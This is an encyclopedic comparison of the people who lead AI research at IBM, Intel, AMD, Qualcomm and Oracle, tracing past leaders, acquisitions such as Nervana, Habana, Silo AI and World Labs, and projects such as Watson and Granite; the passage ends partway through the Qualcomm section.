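# Heads of AI research at IBM, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and Oracle compared

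## Who is in charge of AI research at each company today?

IBM, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and Oracle are American technology companies that supply much of the hardware, software and rented computing capacity used for artificial intelligence (AI). All five do AI research, though they do not lead in developing the most capable models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Much of their research concerns chips, the software that drives them, and ways to make models smaller and cheaper to run.

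The five companies organise AI research differently. At IBM, the director of a research laboratory leads it, and at AMD, the head of a product group does. Intel's chief executive holds part of the job, and at Oracle two separate organisations do the research. In this comparison, a company's head of AI research is the most senior person directly responsible for that research, whatever their title.

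### What the five companies sell

IBM sells software and consulting to large organisations. Its main AI product is watsonx, a platform on which businesses build and run models. IBM also publishes a family of language models called Granite, makes mainframe computers, and offers quantum computing over the cloud.

Intel designs and manufactures processors. Its AI products include Xeon server processors, Gaudi accelerators, chips for personal computers that run AI models locally, and OpenVINO, a software toolkit. In November 2026 Intel expanded an agreement with Microsoft that covers Xeon processors and advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit) for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Intel also designs custom chips for other companies. *Intel CEO's Hiring Strategy Reflects Big Bet On ASICs* (Martin, 2026) put that business at close to $2 billion a year, citing Intel's finance chief.

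AMD sells graphics processing units (GPUs), the standard hardware for training AI, in competition with Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. It also sells EPYC server processors and Ryzen AI chips for personal computers. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) covers the company's July 2026 event, where it launched Helios, its first complete rack of AI equipment.

Qualcomm mainly sells chips for phones, but also for laptops, headsets and cars. It specialises in on-device AI, which means running a model on the device instead of sending the data to a data centre. On its *AI Research* page, the company argues for a "hybrid" arrangement in which devices and the cloud share the work.

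Oracle sells databases and business applications, and rents out computing capacity through Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, which AI developers use to train and run models. Oracle also buys from the chipmakers. In October 2026, Intel announced plans for a wider collaboration to support AI on Oracle's cloud.

### Basic terms

An AI accelerator is a chip that trains or runs AI models faster than a general-purpose processor can. One example is AMD's Instinct MI455X, a GPU for data centres.

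A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, so a model stops being one as more capable models are released. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it was released in March 2023 but is no longer one.

IBM's Granite models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and run the models. Developers of open-weight models may or may not publish the training data and code.

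Open-source AI is a stronger and disputed standard, under which the developer releases code with the weights and, on some definitions, information about the data. The dispute is mostly about the data. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, adopted a definition of open-source AI that requires detailed information about training data but not always the data itself. Critics wanted it to require the data too. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, meet the stricter test because the institute publishes their weights, code and training data.

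### Three kinds of post

IBM Research is the clearest example among the five companies of a corporate research laboratory, a central organisation kept apart from the product divisions. The director of such a laboratory can back work that may take many years to reach a product. IBM's director of research, Jay Gambetta, is a physicist who previously ran its quantum business. His remit covers artificial intelligence, semiconductors and quantum computing, according to IBM's biography page, *Dr. Jay M. Gambetta*. Because AI is only one of these fields, people below him presumably handle much of the detailed direction of AI projects.

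An AI product group builds and sells AI chips, software or services, and may do research as part of that work. Its head is responsible for sales and release dates as well as technical results, which favours research with a customer in mind. Vamsi Boppana at AMD and Greg Pavlik at Oracle both hold posts of this kind, though Pavlik's is broader. His official Oracle biography, *Greg Pavlik*, describes him as responsible for "strategy, service definition, applied science, and delivery" across the company's cloud portfolio, which makes research one of his four duties.

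A chief executive or chief technology officer may also set the direction of research personally. They seldom choose individual projects, but they decide which teams exist, who runs them and how much money they get. During a reorganisation, those decisions can matter more than any research agenda. Among the five companies, the example is Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan.

Jilei Hou heads Qualcomm AI Research, which has features of both a laboratory and a product group. Qualcomm says its mission is to make breakthroughs in fundamental research and then scale them across industries. Hou has an engineering title and speaks of speeding up the path from research to commercial products. The organisation fits better with the laboratories because it exists for research and publishes widely, though it covers only AI, unlike IBM Research, which covers all of computing.

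### The position in December 2026

"Not stated" in the table means that the company's own page about the person or the laboratory omits the point.

| Company | Person | Exact title | Date of appointment | Reporting line | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Jay Gambetta | Director of Research and IBM Fellow | Not stated; in post by May 2026 | Not stated | Director of a corporate research laboratory |
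| Intel | Lip-Bu Tan | Chief Executive Officer | March 2025; took over the AI Group in November 2025 | Board of directors | Chief executive |
| Intel | Pushkar Ranade | Chief Technology Officer and Chief of Staff to the CEO | 4 May 2026; interim from December 2025 | Lip-Bu Tan | Chief technology officer |
| Intel | Kevork Kechichian | Executive Vice President and General Manager, Data Center Group | September 2025; AI chip group added in 2026 | Lip-Bu Tan | Head of an AI product group |
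| Intel (Intel Labs) | No confirmed holder; Rich Uhlig in an undated biography | Director, Intel Labs | Not stated | Chief technology and AI officer in 2025; unclear since | Director of a corporate research laboratory |
| AMD | Vamsi Boppana | Senior Vice President, Artificial Intelligence Group | Not stated; in post by July 2026 | Not stated | Head of an AI product group |
| Qualcomm | Jilei Hou | SVP Engineering, Qualcomm AI Research | Not stated | Not stated | Director of a corporate research laboratory |
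| Oracle | Greg Pavlik | Executive Vice President, AI and Data Management Services, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure | Not stated | Not stated | Head of an AI product group |
| Oracle (Oracle Labs) | Craig Stephen, probably | Executive Vice President, Research & Development | Not stated; in post by June 2026 | Not stated | Director of a corporate research laboratory |

Some entries are more current than others. Intel's come from a list of executives from late November 2026. Those for IBM, AMD and Oracle Labs come from company pages from May to July, and Pavlik's biography has no date, so the table would not show a reshuffle at any of the three companies this autumn. Hou's entry is the least reliable because the title comes from a quotation that Qualcomm still displayed in October 2026, on a page whose newest item dates from December 2024.

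IBM and AMD each have one obvious candidate for head of AI research, and so does Qualcomm if Hou is still in the job. No single person fits that description at Intel or Oracle.

### Why Intel is a hard case

Intel had a single head of AI research for about seven months. In April 2025, soon after he arrived, Tan made Sachin Katti chief technology and AI officer. A company spokesperson confirmed to Tom's Hardware that Katti would lead Intel Labs, the company's central research organisation, as well as AI strategy and the plan for AI products (*CEO reorganizes Intel with new CTO and AI lead*). Katti left for OpenAI that November, and Intel said in a statement that Tan would take on the role himself (Bloomberg, *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year*, 2025). According to a staff memo quoted in CRN's *Intel CEO Admits AI Group Has Seen 'Considerable Change' With Leader's Exit*,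 Tan took charge of the AI Group and the Advanced Technologies Group, "effective immediately".

Intel has since split the job. Jean-Didier Allegrucci and the AI chip engineers he leads now report to Kechichian, whom Intel hired in September 2025 to run its data-centre business. The change, which CRN covered in *Intel Taps Ex-Arm, HPE Exec For Data Center Systems Post*, reversed Tan's decision a year earlier to separate AI accelerators from that business.

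Intel put Ranade in charge of longer-range technology. When it made him interim chief technology officer, it created a CTO Office for quantum computing, advanced interconnects (the links between chips) and novel materials (Intel, 2025). It made the appointment permanent in May 2026, with a remit of quantum computing, neuromorphic computing, photonics and novel materials. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's structure, and photonic chips use light instead of electric current. Both could serve AI, but neither list includes AI research as such, and neither announcement mentions Intel Labs. The same is true of Ranade's current biography, Intel's *Pushkar Ranade*, which confirms that he reports directly to Tan.

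In mid-2025 Intel said that Intel Labs had over 700 staff, including physicists, neuroscientists and anthropologists. Intel's website names only one director of the labs, Rich Uhlig, in an undated biography titled *Dr. Richard (Rich) A. Uhlig*. The biography places him in a Technology, Systems Architecture and Client Group, which has no counterpart among Intel's present business units, so the page is probably several years old. Uhlig may still hold the post, but the biography is poor evidence that he does. In late November 2026 Intel's *Executive Leadership* page listed 15 people, none with a title that covers AI research or Intel Labs. The two with "chief technology" in their titles were Ranade and Naga Chandrasekaran, who runs the contract manufacturing business.

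Tan is the nearest thing Intel has to a head of AI research, largely by default. He took over the role from Katti, and both Ranade and Kechichian report to him. No appointment in the past three months has changed this. At the start of September, Intel was closing a laboratory in Israel that worked on AI agents and on making models cheaper to run, cutting 13 jobs, according to Globes' *Intel shuts down Israel AI lab*. Intel's internal explanation was geographical, and the company declined to comment.

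### Why Oracle is a hard case

Intel divided what had been a single post. Oracle has two organisations that could be considered responsible for AI research, and they do not appear to share a head below the top of the company. Pavlik's group does applied science for the cloud business. Oracle Labs is a research laboratory with nine locations, and it works on much more than AI. Several of its research directors, for example, work on GraalVM, a system for compiling and running programs.

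Craig Stephen is probably the head of Oracle Labs, but its alphabetical staff list, *Our Researchers*, does not mark anyone as being in charge. He has the highest rank on the list, executive vice president for research and development. Eric Sedlar is a senior vice president, which is normally a lower rank, but he is also "Technical Director Oracle Labs", the only title on the list that refers to directing the whole laboratory. The two may well divide the job between management and science.

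In June 2026 Oracle listed 25 executive titles, and none covered AI research or Oracle Labs. The closest was executive vice president for "Healthcare and AI Data Platform", which is a product post. The list also included an executive vice president for Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, to whom Pavlik may report. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, held the top post as executive chairman and chief technology officer. He has the authority to direct both organisations, but his title does not show that he runs their AI research. For most purposes Pavlik is the better answer, because AI is the centre of Pavlik's job but only part of the laboratory's work.

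### Whose statements carry what authority

These differences affect how much weight to give a public statement. A research head is usually the best source on what the researchers are working on and whether a technical claim is sound, but can rarely commit the company to a product, a budget or a position on legislation. A comment by Gambetta or Hou on the future of AI is therefore good evidence of expert opinion inside the company and weaker evidence of what the company will do.

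Tan's memo of November 2025 changed who ran Intel's AI teams on the day it went out. His remarks at a conference in San Francisco a year later described an ambition and did not commit the company. Peddie (2026) reported in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that Tan wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new chip architecture, possibly neuromorphic, and that his benchmark is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The project could easily outlast his time as chief executive, but it deserves some weight because neuromorphic computing was already part of Ranade's remit.

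Policy officers speak for the company to governments. Robin Colwell, who joined Intel in December 2025 from the White House's National Economic Council, leads its dealings with policymakers and regulators worldwide. A statement from someone in that post is the best guide to what the company wants from lawmakers, but it may not reflect what the company's researchers believe. Policy officers have no authority over what those researchers study.

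Boppana and Pavlik head product groups and are responsible for both research and selling its results. Their forecasts about AI need more careful reading because they are partly forecasts about demand for their own products.

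## Who has led AI research at IBM and Intel?

IBM has kept its AI research in one central laboratory, whose directors tend to stay for years. Intel bought AI start-ups, moved its AI chip work from one division to another, and twice lost the executive it had put in charge of AI.

### The directors of IBM Research

John Kelly became director of IBM Research in 2007 and backed Watson, the question-answering system that made the laboratory famous. In 2015 he moved to a broader post that included the Watson business, and Arvind Krishna took over the laboratory. Krishna has been IBM's chief executive since April 2020. Darío Gil, an electrical engineer, became director in 2019. He was the laboratory's twelfth director and led more than 3,000 researchers, according to *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute Welcomes IBM's Dr. Darío Gil to Its Board* (2024).

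| Director | Term | Executives who ran AI research |
|---|---|---|
| John Kelly | 2007–2015 | David Ferrucci (Watson, until 2012); Guruduth Banavar (cognitive computing) |
| Arvind Krishna | 2015–2019 | Banavar; then Darío Gil (AI and quantum computing) |
| Darío Gil | 2019–2025 | Sriram Raghavan (AI research as a whole); David Cox (AI models) |
| Jay Gambetta | Since October 2025 | David Cox (language models) |

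Raghavan had the broadest role of the AI executives. As vice president of IBM Research AI, he led over 750 scientists and engineers, according to MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Sriram Raghavan*. That would be roughly a quarter of the laboratory's researchers. He has since moved to the software business, where IBM's *Sriram Raghavan* lists him as general manager of IBM Software in India and of a Software Innovation Lab that helps turn research into products. It is unclear whether anyone took over all his responsibilities. Cox runs the language models, and Ruchir Puri has served as the laboratory's chief scientist, a post that covers more than AI.

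### Why a quantum physicist directs the laboratory

Gambetta has a doctorate in physics from Griffith University in Australia and held faculty posts at Yale and Waterloo. He then spent nearly 15 years at IBM, more than six of them as vice president in charge of quantum computing, according to Treon's *IBM Names Jay Gambetta as Director of IBM Research*.

Krishna explained the choice in an email to staff, made public in *IBM Names New Director of IBM Research* (Krishna, 2025). Gambetta would start on 1 October and report to Krishna. The argument for choosing him was mainly commercial. Krishna wrote that Gambetta understood that research has to deliver value to IBM and its clients as well as to science, and that he had turned quantum computing from basic science into systems clients already use. Krishna did not mention any work by Gambetta in AI, though he listed AI first among the fields the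 laboratory would continue to pursue.

The appointment also fits IBM's strategy, since the company hopes to lead in quantum computing and is among the front-runners there, whereas its language models compete with those of much richer developers. In October 2026 it entered the third stage of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Independent experts will test whether IBM can build a fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that keeps working despite errors in its parts (IBM, 2026). A month later IBM announced a processor designed to carry out 10,000 operations accurately across 520 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. It plans to pass 1,000 qubits in 2027 (IBM, 2026).

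IBM's main academic partnership in AI has moved in the same direction. The company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded a joint AI laboratory in 2017. In 2026 they added quantum computing to its work and renamed it the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, with Gambetta as its IBM chair.

Gil left IBM to become Under Secretary for Science and Innovation at the US Department of Energy. President Trump nominated him in January 2025, and he took office on 26 September. His remit includes the department's Office of Science, which funds much of the country's basic research in the physical sciences and oversees ten national laboratories. That November he also became director of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to combine the department's supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The department also funds the Quantum Science Center at Oak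 Ridge National Laboratory, with which IBM (2026) and AMD launched a platform for research on quantum error correction.

### Ferrucci and DeepQA

David Ferrucci led the team that built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. The quiz suited research because its clues cover almost any subject and use puns and indirect wording. Contestants also lose money for wrong answers, so a machine has to estimate how likely it is to be right before it buzzes in.

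Ferrucci and colleagues described the software, DeepQA, in *Building Watson* (2010). One of their examples was the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country". DeepQA handled a clue in five steps:

1. It analysed the grammar of the clue to find what kind of answer to look for, in this case a country.
2. It ran many different searches over a stored library of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, without using the internet, and extracted possible answers from the results. The aim at this point was to miss nothing. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was somewhere among the top 250 candidates.
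3. Quick, cheap tests reduced the candidates to about 100.
4. It searched again for evidence on each remaining candidate, for example by putting the candidate into the clue and looking for passages that matched. More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence. Some compared wording, while others checked dates, locations or whether the candidate was the right type of thing.
5. It merged different names for the same answer and combined the scores into a single estimate of confidence. A statistical model set the weight of each score, having learned from thousands of old clues with known answers. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough.

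The Chile clue shows why one kind of evidence was not enough. Bolivia appears often in texts about Chile's borders because the two countries have a long-running dispute, so counting mentions favours Bolivia. Geographical evidence favours Argentina, which ranked first in the combined score.

In February 2011, Watson played two games, aired over three evenings, against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the quiz's most successful champions. It won with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Part of the margin came from Watson's ability to press the buzzer faster and more consistently than a person. Watson famously answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, but its confidence score was low and it had bet only $947.

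### Rometty and cognitive computing

Ferrucci left IBM in 2012, the year Ginni Rometty became chief executive. After he left, control of Watson passed from a researcher to executives with sales targets. Rometty made Watson the centre of a business in what IBM called "cognitive computing", or systems that learn from data and deal with people in ordinary language. In January 2014 IBM set up a Watson Group under Mike Rhodin, an executive from its software business, and promised to invest $1 billion in it. IBM soon used the Watson name for a wide range of products, many of which had little technically in common with DeepQA.

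Health care was the most ambitious part. IBM created Watson Health in 2015 and bought companies that held medical data and images, including Merge Healthcare for $1 billion and Truven Health Analytics for $2.6 billion.

Recommending cancer treatments was much harder than answering quiz clues. DeepQA had learned from thousands of clues with agreed answers, but oncologists often disagree about the best treatment, and the result may not be known for years. IBM relied on specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to teach Watson for Oncology, its main cancer product, which treatments to prefer.

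A separate project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston never reached routine use with patients. University of Texas auditors found in 2016 that the centre had spent more than $62 million on it. They examined contracts and payments, and expressly gave no opinion on whether the technology worked.

Ross and Swetlitz (2018), reporting for the medical news site STAT, obtained internal IBM presentations that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations by Watson for Oncology. According to the presentations, this was partly because the system was trained on a small number of invented patients instead of real cases. In one example, the system suggested treating a severely bleeding patient with a drug that can cause bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that this patient was hypothetical and part of a test, and the reporters found no case of a patient harmed by the advice.

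Kelly, who by then oversaw Watson Health, defended it in an August 2018 post, *Watson Health: Setting the Record Straight*. He wrote that 230 hospitals and health organisations were using IBM's cancer products and that critics had ignored clients who found them helpful. IBM could also cite Somashekhar and colleagues (2018), who compared Watson with a panel of doctors at an Indian hospital on 638 breast cancer cases and found that they agreed on 93%. That included treatments Watson had only marked "for consideration", and some of the researchers worked for IBM. Even complete agreement would show only that Watson could match the panel, which is useful where specialists are scarce but does not establish that patients lived longer.

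On balance the criticism is stronger, because IBM had marketed the product as a major advance in cancer care before it had evidence of better results for patients. In January 2022, under Krishna, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm. The companies did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at more than $1 billion, well below what IBM had paid for the acquisitions. IBM said the sale would help it concentrate on its cloud and AI platforms. The business now operates as Merative.

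### Granite and David Cox

Granite, which IBM first released in 2023, is a more modest programme than Watson. David Cox leads its research. Tech Brew's *Why IBM is focused on small language models* (2025) gave his title as vice president for AI models at IBM Research. Cox was a professor at Harvard before he joined IBM to direct its joint laboratory with MIT, which he still leads with MIT's Aude Oliva.

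In IBM Research's interview *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, Cox explained why he prefers small models. Models with more parameters cost more to run. He said developers can match a large model a year later with one a tenth of the size, so a model with 7 billion parameters can now do what once took 70 billion. He concluded that competing to build the largest model eventually becomes "foolish", because the lead is expensive and brief.

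This is a reasonable strategy for a company whose customers want to process documents cheaply on their own computers. It is less useful to customers who need the best model available now, and IBM does not rely on Granite alone. In August 2026 it agreed to build OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6, into the platform its consultants use with clients (IBM, 2026).

IBM released Granite 4.2 the same month. The models come in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, and IBM trained each from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to TensorMax's *Granite 4.2 drops with agentic capabilities* (2026). They can reason through a problem before answering and use other software to carry out tasks. Their Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification.

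IBM, which develops the Granite models, scored 95% in Stanford University's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest of any developer, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM Granite 4.0 Achieves 2x Faster AI Inference Speeds*. The index measures how much developers publish about their models. Publishing more makes a model easier to examine, but the index does not measure safety or ability.

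Cox also wants to make language models behave more like ordinary software. His team's Mellea project lets programmers call a model through defined functions instead of one long prompt. A function in the accompanying Granite Libraries can check whether an answer is a hallucination (a false statement produced by the model) before a user sees it. Watson's DeepQA system used quite different technology, but it also had separate components that tested an answer before giving it.

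### Intel buys Nervana, then Habana

Naveen Rao, a chip designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, co-founded Nervana Systems in 2014 to build chips for neural networks. Intel bought the company in August 2016 for an undisclosed price, which press reports put between $350 million and just over $400 million. In 2017 Rao became head of Intel's new AI Products Group, which made him the first person at Intel with company-wide responsibility for AI products.

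Nervana's designers left out the graphics functions of a GPU and let software decide which data to keep close to the processor's arithmetic units, so that less time and energy would be wasted moving data. The first chip, Lake Crest, served only as a test platform for software developers. Intel presented two commercial chips in November 2019, one for training models and one for running them after training, known as inference. By then Nvidia had had three more years to improve its chips and the software that developers used with them.

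In December 2019, a month after that launch, Intel bought the Israeli start-up Habana Labs for about $2 billion. Habana also made separate chips for training and inference, called Gaudi and Goya, so the two product lines overlapped almost completely. At the end of January 2020, Intel stopped developing Nervana's training chip and said it would supply the inference chip only to meet existing commitments. It said that Habana offered one programmable design for both jobs and that customers had influenced the decision. Rao left early in 2020. He later founded Unconventional AI, which is trying to build computers with energy efficiency closer to the brain's. Tan now describes a similar goal at Intel.

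Habana lasted longer but did not solve Intel's problem. Gaudi missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million, a target CRN called modest. In January 2025 Intel shelved Falcon Shores, its next attempt at an AI chip to challenge Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan flattens leadership structure, names new AI chief* (2025).

### The heads of Intel Labs

Intel Labs had its own leaders, while Rao and his successors built products. Justin Rattner ran the labs as chief technology officer until June 2013, when he stepped down under a company rule that barred corporate officers over 65 (Burt, 2013, *Intel's Rattner Resigns as CTO, Head of Intel Labs*). Mike Mayberry later led the labs before moving to work on Intel's manufacturing technology.

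Rich Uhlig took over Intel's laboratory in December 2018. He had joined Intel in 1996 and become known for his work on virtualization, which lets one computer behave as several. He also knew the AI work because he had previously directed the laboratory's systems and software research, including machine learning, according to Intel (2018).

Under Uhlig, AI work spanned several projects. In December 2020 the laboratory presented five main research areas, which AnandTech discussed with him in *The Intel Moonshot Division*. The most direct AI research was machine programming, the use of AI to write software. Another area was security for federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The other three were neuromorphic computing and photonics, which could make AI hardware more efficient, and quantum computing.

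The laboratory's place within Intel changed more often than its research did. Greg Lavender took responsibility for it when he joined as chief technology officer in 2021, and Sachin Katti took over when Lavender retired in April 2025.

### Katti and Ranade

Katti had been a Stanford professor for nearly 15 years and had run Intel's networking business. In his seven months in charge of AI, he produced a new strategy of using different chips for the two stages of running a language model. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. In one Intel test, an Nvidia GPU handled the prompt and an Intel accelerator wrote the answer. Katti said this gave 70% more performance per dollar than using one type of chip for both stages. The result was promising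 for Intel, though the system still needed a chip from its main competitor.

Katti announced his move to OpenAI in November 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that Katti would design and build its computing infrastructure, according to *Intel CEO to oversee its AI efforts after executive departs for OpenAI* (Nellis, Dastin and Cherney, 2025). Bloomberg reported in *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI's Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026) that by March 2026 he was partly responsible for OpenAI's data-centre programme. Intel also lost Saurabh Kulkarni, who managed its data-centre AI products under Katti, to AMD in the same month.

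Pushkar Ranade, who became permanent chief technology officer in May 2026, has a doctorate in engineering from Berkeley. Intel (2025) gave his speciality as the physics and manufacture of transistors, which is far from AI models but suits his responsibilities, mostly new kinds of hardware.

He has also changed what Intel expects of its senior scientists. In August 2026 Intel replaced the title of Fellow, which it had used for 44 years, with "distinguished engineer". Ranade told staff that technical leaders must combine vision with "measurable tactical progress", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel scraps 44-year-old 'Fellow' title for top scientists*. Pay did not change. The new standard could discourage research that takes a decade to show results, including work on the brain-like chip that Tan wants.

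### What AI research Intel Labs still does

Intel cut its workforce from 108,900 to about 85,100 during 2025, as CRN's *Intel Confirms Data Center Group Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Results* reported. Intel has not published a breakdown for Intel Labs. Neuromorphic and quantum computing survived the cuts, according to *Intel, behind in AI chips, bets on quantum and neuromorphic processors* (2026).

In a neuromorphic chip, artificial neurons communicate through brief signals and use little energy when they are not signaling. The laboratory's largest system, Hala Point, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each far more complicated, so Hala Point is far from meeting Tan's 20-watt benchmark.

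Intel also features the laboratory's work on optical chiplets, small components that send data between chips as light. Faster links would help large AI systems, which spend much of their time moving data. Hala Point and the optical chiplet both date from 2024, before the deepest cuts, so they are weak evidence of how much work continues. It is unclear whether the research on machine programming and federated learning is continuing.

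Intel's research on language models has shrunk. The Israeli laboratory that Intel was closing in September had worked in the field for about a decade under Moshe Waserblatt. It had published more than 50 papers and collaborated with Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to Globes. Its work on running models cheaply had a more immediate commercial use than neuromorphic chips.

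## Who has led AI research at AMD, Qualcomm and Oracle?

AMD has gained most of its AI leaders by buying the companies they worked for. Qualcomm also recruited Max Welling, its best-known AI researcher, through an acquisition, but Jilei Hou has run its AI research since 2017. Oracle has research groups, though the executives who decide how many data centres it builds have far more influence on the field.

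### How AMD brought its AI work together

AMD completed its purchase of Xilinx in February 2022 for about $49 billion in stock. Xilinx made field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a customer can rearrange after manufacture. It had also designed an AI processor that AMD later built into its Ryzen laptop chips.

Xilinx's chief executive, Victor Peng, rejoined AMD when it acquired Xilinx. He had first joined when AMD bought his employer, the graphics chip designer ATI, according to CRN's *AMD President, AI Strategy Leader Victor Peng To Retire*. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, put him in charge of AI strategy across the company. In May 2023 she told investors that AMD had recently moved its AI teams into a single organisation, led by Peng, that would plan the hardware and develop the software for it.

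Software was the more urgent problem. Most AI developers wrote programs for Nvidia's software platform, CUDA. AMD's equivalent, ROCm, was less mature and worked on fewer chips. Separate teams at AMD had also been writing AI software for different products, which made it harder to offer developers one dependable system.

Peng retired on 30 August 2024, and AMD divided his responsibilities. Vamsi Boppana, who already ran the AI Group, also took over the Instinct data-centre accelerators, while Salil Raje remained in charge of chips for cars, factories and other equipment. Both began reporting directly to Su, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD President Victor Peng retires* (2024). Boppana had joined Xilinx in 2008 and had worked on both AI software and hardware plans. He was now in charge of both the accelerators and the software that ran on them, while Intel was still moving its AI chips between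 divisions.

AMD also had a corporate research laboratory, AMD Research, outside this line of succession. It had contributed to AI, supercomputing and memory technology. Its founder, Alan Lee, left after 15 years, according to APH Networks' *Head Of AMD’s Influential Research Group Leaves Amid Other Exec Changes*, and AMD did not immediately name a successor. By the time Peng retired, the AI Group was the centre of the company's AI work.

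### Silo AI and its open models

In July 2024 AMD agreed to buy Silo AI, a Finnish company that built AI systems for businesses such as Allianz and Rolls-Royce, for about $665 million in cash. It completed the purchase that August. A client quoted in the announcement by AMD (2024) said Silo AI had 300 scientists and engineers. More than 125 had doctorates, according to The FPS Review.

Peter Sarlin, Silo AI's co-founder and chief executive, stayed on to lead the team and reported to Boppana. A 4YFN conference biography, *Peter Sarlin*, lists him as a corporate vice president at AMD and a professor of practice at Aalto University.

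Silo AI had trained large language models on AMD chips when most developers used Nvidia's, which gave it experience that few companies outside AMD had. It trained them on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with more than 12,000 AMD accelerators. Its open-weight models included Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model for Finnish and English, and Viking, a family of models for the Nordic languages.

There is too little Finnish text to train a large model well on Finnish alone, so Silo AI and its university partners also trained Poro on much larger amounts of English and computer code. Luukkonen and colleagues (2024) found in *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* that the model handled Finnish substantially better than existing models did. The finding matters for other languages with limited text, though it does not show how little text would be enough.

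AMD has also trained its own models. In March 2025 it released Instella, a language model with 3 billion parameters, together with its training code and details of its data. AMD trained it from scratch on 128 of its MI300X accelerators. In AMD's tests, Instella did better than other fully open models of its size, but it was far too small to compete with frontier models. AMD built it mainly to show outside developers that they could train a model on AMD hardware and to give them code they could copy.

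### World Labs and Fei-Fei Li

On 28 September 2026 AMD agreed to buy another AI laboratory, the San Francisco start-up World Labs, for stock worth about $8.2 billion, about 12 times what it paid for the earlier one. AMD announced on 16 November that it had completed the deal, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). World Labs' co-founder Fei-Fei Li became AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist and reports to Su.

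Li became known for ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that her laboratory began building in the late 2000s. In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won a contest based on ImageNet by a wide margin, which persuaded many researchers to take up the technique. Li was later the founding director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI institute. She founded World Labs with Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall at the start of 2024 (Dina, 2026, *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*).

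World Labs develops world models. Unlike language models, which learn mainly from text, these learn from video and other records of physical space so that they can predict how a scene will look or how an object will move. Oreskovic gives the example of a bouncing ball in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (2026). World Labs' product Marble turns text, images or video into a three-dimensional scene that a user can explore. Its newer model, Atlas, takes flat images and predicts what a camera would see from other positions. Robots could learn in such simulated places before anyone tries them in real ones, but they may fail if the simulated physics is wrong.

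AMD had invested in World Labs twice before the purchase, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*, and in 2025 the two companies began working together to train and run World Labs' models more efficiently on AMD's GPUs. Nvidia, another investor in World Labs, also develops world models, so the purchase gives AMD a research team in a field where its main competitor already had one.

AMD's stated reason for the purchase is that chip designers need to know what future models will require. A data-centre chip takes several years to develop, so AMD has to choose its memory and arithmetic units long before customers settle on the models they will run. Gibson (2026) reported in *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* that AMD expected World Labs' knowledge of models to help shape its product plans. The argument is sound, but it does not by itself justify the price. AMD already learns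 much from customers who train far larger models, and it could have continued the partnership without buying the company.

World Labs (2026) described a more ambitious plan. Johnson and Mildenhall would continue to lead its team with Li, and the team would become a "frontier research organization" inside AMD that contributes to widely accessible open models. After the deal closed, AMD confirmed that the researchers would keep working on foundational models and also advise its engineers, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). Those two duties may conflict when a chip deadline approaches. AMD has not disclosed how many people joined.

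After the deal, Boppana is no longer the only obvious candidate for head of AI research at AMD. Li has the higher rank and a clear research post, which makes her the better answer for research on new models. Boppana's group has been responsible for AI software and accelerators, and coverage of the deal mentions no change to it. It is unclear whether Silo AI's researchers will stay with him or move to Li.

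### Max Welling and Jilei Hou at Qualcomm

Qualcomm's AI research grew partly out of its links with the University of Amsterdam, where Max Welling is a professor. The company and the university opened a joint laboratory, QUVA, in 2015. In 2017 Qualcomm bought Scyfer, a start-up Welling co-founded, and made him a vice president of technology.

Welling was already one of the most cited researchers in machine learning. With Diederik Kingma he had invented the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into short codes and generate new examples from such codes. At Qualcomm his colleagues worked on compressing neural networks and video, and on networks that recognise a pattern whichever way it is turned. He left in 2021 to lead a new Microsoft laboratory in Amsterdam that used AI to simulate molecules. In 2024 he co-founded CuspAI, which uses AI to search for new materials.

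After his departure, Jilei Hou remained Qualcomm's head of AI research. Hou has a doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of California, San Diego, and joined Qualcomm in 2003. He worked on several generations of mobile network technology and ran the company's research centre in China before returning to San Diego in 2017 to take charge of AI. In 2018 Qualcomm combined its AI research teams under the name Qualcomm AI Research.

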